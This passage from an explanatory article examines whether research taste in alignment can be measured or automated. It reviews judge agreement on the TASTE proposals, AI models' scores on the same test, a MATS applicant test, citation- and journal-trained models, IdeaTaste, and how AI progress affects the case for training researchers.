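The discussions partly address this concern. Two people can talk each other into the same mistake, but that would not bring them closer to another pair who talked separately. Averaging the two partners' original scores produced only 57 per cent agreement, so talking seems to have added something beyond pooling their opinions.

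Baig and colleagues used an AI model to sort 129 disagreements from the recordings by cause. About 37 per cent came from misreading a proposal, confusing text, not knowing about earlier work, or uncertainty over how far a proposal had to answer the question. A conversation can clear up most of these in minutes. Another 44 per cent were more substantial because researchers expected different results from a technique or weighed importance, novelty and ease differently. The judges had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each, so some of the early disagreement probably came from haste rather than a lack of shared taste.

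Even so, the judges were confident in only about a fifth of the comparisons they made after discussion, and some of those may have been easy because one proposal was plainly bad. The people account requires experienced researchers to agree on harder cases too, and there was no sign of that in the test. But few of the ten judges had been in the field long enough to count as senior, so a panel of established research leaders might have agreed more.

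The proposals were all empirical, so the test provides no evidence about taste in alignment theory. Baig and colleagues mention a dataset of expert ratings of conceptual arguments as the closest related work. But theorists can agree that an argument is sound and still disagree about whether its subject is worth three years of work. Agreement could well be lower on theory proposals than on empirical ones, because theorists have fewer finished projects whose results could settle their disagreements.

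### How AI models did on the same test

To test AI models, Baig and colleagues needed pairs of proposals with a reasonably clear winner. They used only pairs in which one judge had scored both proposals confidently after discussion, with scores at least two points apart, and they included no proposal in more than ten pairs. This left 92 pairs. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the chosen winner 77 per cent of the time.

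Seven of the 92 pairs produced only ties, so the estimate uses only the other 85. Counting the seven as coin flips would lower it to about 75 per cent. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 per cent. All these figures come from clear-cut cases, and three of the ten judges supplied 79 of the 92 winners. The figures therefore don't measure how often safety researchers agree in general.

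Nineteen models scored between 41 and 60 per cent. Claude Fable 5 did best but was only narrowly above chance, and with so few pairs each score is uncertain by about ten points. When shown the questions, Fable 5 got 69 per cent right on pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but only 31 per cent on pairs that answered the same one. On same-question pairs, the models tended to pick the proposal that answered the question more directly, despite instructions to judge the idea itself. Hiding the question raised five leading models' accuracy on these pairs by an average of 17 points. There were only 18 such pairs, but the result suggests that part of the gap comes from a correctable tendency.

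One reader objected that only the people had discussed the proposals. A member of the team agreed that a fairer conclusion might be that models did worse than pairs of researchers who had talked. The newest model the team tested dates from July 2026, so the scores may understate what current models can do.

### A taste test for applicants

In 2026, MATS tested some applicants' research taste by asking them to evaluate a made-up research direction. Mentors later ranked the applicants they wanted. An unsigned analysis, *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, compares the test results with those rankings. It isn't on MATS's website, but it probably came from somebody working with the programme, because it uses the kind of detailed applicant records that normally only MATS would hold.

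The analysis covers 393 applicants for empirical research, of whom about a quarter made at least one mentor's list. It measures the test's accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen applicant who made a list had a higher test score than a randomly chosen applicant who did not. A useless test has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. The taste test had an AUC of 0.63, with a plausible range from 0.57 to 0.69, so it is a weak but probably real predictor. Mentors listed 47 per cent of applicants in the top grade and 12 per cent of those in the bottom grade.

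MATS's general application score, which combines research experience, technical skill and soft skills, did about equally well, with an AUC of 0.62. The two scores had almost no correlation (0.03, where 1 would be a perfect match), so the taste test may measure something that the application score does not. But the correlation is low partly because everyone in the sample had already passed a cut-off on the application score, which leaves less variation in that score. *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, from the same set of analyses, estimates that adding the first part of the taste test to the application score would raise the AUC by about 0.05, though the true gain could be close to zero.

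Mentors rarely ranked the 24 applicants whom MATS had flagged for misusing AI, despite those applicants' high scores, so mentors apparently knew the test results. Some of the test's accuracy may therefore come from mentors using the results.

A mentor's ranking is also a prediction about an applicant, made before any research has taken place, and so is a score on MATS's coding test. *MATS fellow selection* found that the coding test predicted who got in across three cohorts but had roughly no correlation with how mentors later rated the fellows' work. The taste test could turn out the same way. Mentors had not yet evaluated anyone who took it when the analysis appeared in May 2026.

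### Training models on citations and journals

Other researchers have measured taste by what happened to papers after publication, without using expert judges. In a small 2025 test called TastyBench, AI models compared the core ideas of 38 papers on training language models by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) and picked the better idea in each pair. The testers then checked whether the resulting ranking matched how quickly the papers had gathered citations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did about equally badly on the test.

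A much larger study had a more encouraging result. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period, one cited far more than the other. They trained models to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked the right paper in both orders, so guessing independently each time would score about 25 per cent. Training raised one medium-sized open model's score from 69.7 to 82.7 per cent. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6 per cent without special training.

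The difference from TastyBench is probably largely due to what the models could see. TastyBench removed the results from its descriptions, whereas an abstract usually includes them. Recognising an important result is easier than recognising a promising idea before anybody has tried it, and researchers need taste for the second task. TastyBench also used papers from one narrow area, which are harder to tell apart.

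Tong and colleagues' data also bear on whether taste transfers between fields. When they trained a second version of the same model on computer science papers alone, its accuracy rose by 6.5 points on physics papers and 3.4 points on mathematics papers. The version trained on all fields gained 16.8 and 9.8 points. Training on computer science alone therefore gave a bit more than a third of the benefit in each field. That fits Nanda's warning about switching fields, though the test measured a model's skill at predicting citations, not a person's research taste.

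Citations partly measure popularity, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important papers go unnoticed for years. If alignment researchers are neglecting a hard conceptual problem, a model trained on their citations will probably neglect it too.

Journals decide what to publish before the citations come in, so their decisions might be a better guide to judgement than citation counts. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, reduced papers to short pitches with the research question and theoretical framing but no methods or results. The task was to identify which of four journal tiers had published each paper, so chance is 25 per cent. They trained models on thousands of earlier examples in each of eight fields. The best model's accuracy ranged from 55 per cent in public administration to 85.5 per cent in psychology.

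In management research they also tested people, with the following results.

| Who judged the 120 management pitches | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 11 leading AI models without special training, on average | 31.1 per cent |
| 174 junior researchers, individually | 31.7 per cent |
| 48 journal editors and board members, individually | 36.2 per cent |
| The same editors and board members, by majority vote | 41.6 per cent |
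| Best specially trained model | 59.2 per cent |

The majority vote leaves out 31 pitches on which the votes tied.

The editors and board members barely agreed on the exact tier. They scored 0.05 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and 0.31 on a measure that gives credit for near misses. Career stage, confidence and familiarity with the topic all failed to predict who would be accurate. This makes it less likely that a more senior panel would have reached higher agreement on the safety proposals, though management research is a very different subject.

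The best trained model had only four billion parameters and learned from about 4,500 examples. That suggests a problem for the people account, because if a field's standards can be recovered from its publication record, a newcomer or a machine might learn them without an apprenticeship. Direct training on examples also worked better than rewarding a model for reasoning its way to the right tier (40.3 per cent), as one would expect if people can recognise good ideas more easily than they can explain why they are good.

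However, a journal's tier is a poor measure of how good an idea was. Li (2026), in *Merit or networks?*, examined where 6,208 economics working papers ended up. The quality of execution accounted for 37 per cent of the variation in placement that Li could explain, the authors' connections for 24 per cent and the quality of the idea for 16 per cent. At the five most prestigious journals, connections accounted for 39 per cent. Among papers with only "fair" ideas, well-connected authors reached those journals 14 per cent of the time and unconnected authors 2 per cent.

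Li scored ideas with the same kind of journal-trained model that Gong and colleagues had developed (Li worked on both studies), so even the 16 per cent depends partly on what journals accept. The trained model's advantage over editors may therefore come from learning which topics and styles each journal publishes. That knowledge is useful to an author, but it would not help anyone choose an important problem that the journals had overlooked.

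A more direct target would be whether an idea worked when somebody tried it. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) has models predict which of two ideas will score higher on a public benchmark. Empirical alignment researchers could do something similar with their own benchmarks. Alignment theory has no benchmarks or agreed ranking of journals, and too few papers to supply thousands of examples. If theorists' taste is a real skill, it will be harder to extract from the written record than taste in psychology or machine learning.

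### Proposing ideas instead of judging them

In the newest test, models come up with research ideas themselves. For *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 research proposals. They then checked how much of the research published in those areas from January to August 2026 had a counterpart among the proposals, and compared this with how often the 2026 papers overlapped with one another. On average, the AI proposals reached 18 per cent of that level.

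The agents chose the same problems as human researchers more often than the same methods. For example, one human team wanted to reduce the time a large model wastes fetching its specialised sub-networks from memory, so they trained the model to reuse the ones it had just loaded. For the same problem, an AI agent proposed leaving the model unchanged and predicting which sub-networks it would need next. Human papers also share problems much more often than methods, so this is only partly a weakness of AI.

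Matching what people later published is a doubtful measure of taste. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models in the study, matched the most human ideas, but reviewers who did not know the source gave its proposals the lowest ratings. The reviewers' opinions are probably more useful. On a scale from 0 to 100, they put the chance of success at 50 for AI proposals and 71 for published work, although the two were close on presentation (58 and 63). Proposals with no human counterpart did worst on expected success, so few of them looked like good ideas that people had missed. But the published work had an advantage because somebody had already carried it out. Most of the models were small or open, and the leading commercial models might do better.

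Models have had mixed results in tests on alignment research. In a 2026 test, researchers hid the follow-up experiments in four alignment papers and let models suggest up to 64 experiments for each paper. Between them, the models suggested all eight hidden experiments from one paper but only two of seven from another. Fable 5 did no better than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6. Good researchers could have followed up the same finding in different ways, so missing an experiment doesn't necessarily show poor taste.

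Baig and colleagues also describe a less formal trial. In December 2025 they picked the best two of 40 AI-written proposals and entered them in the first round of choosing projects to offer Anthropic's fellows. They didn't tell the people choosing that an AI had written the two proposals, and nobody noticed. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last.

### What automation does to both accounts

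AI has advanced much faster on problems whose answers somebody can check. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that solving 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time. Anthropic published its own refutation and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input. Computer scientists had stated the hypothesis precisely more than 20 years earlier, so the AI systems did not have to come up with the question.

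This weakens the simplest form of the results account. If an alignment theorist can state a conjecture that exactly, a proof or counterexample may now take days. A chain of such conjectures therefore need not take decades or many trained mathematicians, though finding the right definitions may still take years.

The refutation also left many other results without support, because computer scientists had proved them by assuming the hypothesis. Those researchers kept their skills, which fits the argument for funding theory as training. But they had also learned which assumptions to trust, and they were wrong about this one.

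The people account depends more on whether AI systems acquire taste. Africa expects people to keep choosing the questions for a while, and the results from TASTE are consistent with that. Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, scored 56 per cent, while the much more capable Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored 51 per cent. The test is too small to measure a trend precisely, but general progress in AI has not obviously made models better at judging safety research.

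Special training could change this quickly. Gong and colleagues trained a small model on a few thousand examples and raised it from around chance to well above the editors' level, and safety researchers could produce their own examples. Judging the TASTE proposals took researchers roughly 90 hours and produced 166 clear preferences before the limit on repeated proposals was applied. At that rate, 4,500 preferences would take about 2,400 hours, or well over a year of one person's work. This estimate is rough because many of the 166 pairs share a proposal and are worth less than separate examples. Still, it is far less time than even ten people would spend in a four-year training cycle.

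A model trained this way would learn the views that today's researchers share, including any shared mistakes. It might also fail to generalise. A member of the TASTE team argued that models would probably be much stronger already if training on one hard-to-check research task easily improved performance on others. Theorists would first have to agree often enough to supply the examples. If they can't, it will be hard to automate their taste, and also hard to show that they share any taste that could be taught.

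Faster AI progress leaves less time for training to become worthwhile. METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in November 2026 that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Suppose that, at the old pace, human alignment research would have stopped affecting the outcome in eight years. At double the pace, it would stop in four, less than the 5.7 years that the mentor in the earlier example needed to break even on training.

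METR's estimate does not cover judgement about vague problems, where people may keep their advantage for longer. But rapid progress on well-specified tasks could determine the outcome even if models' research taste did not improve.

AI may also shorten training. If AI agents can finish a six-month experimental project in two weeks, a trainee could see the results of 13 times as many choices in a year. In the same break-even example, cutting the training cycle from four years to two would lower the horizon needed to break even from 5.7 years to 2.8, so training would be worthwhile again with four years left. Theorists would gain less because finding good definitions would still be slow.
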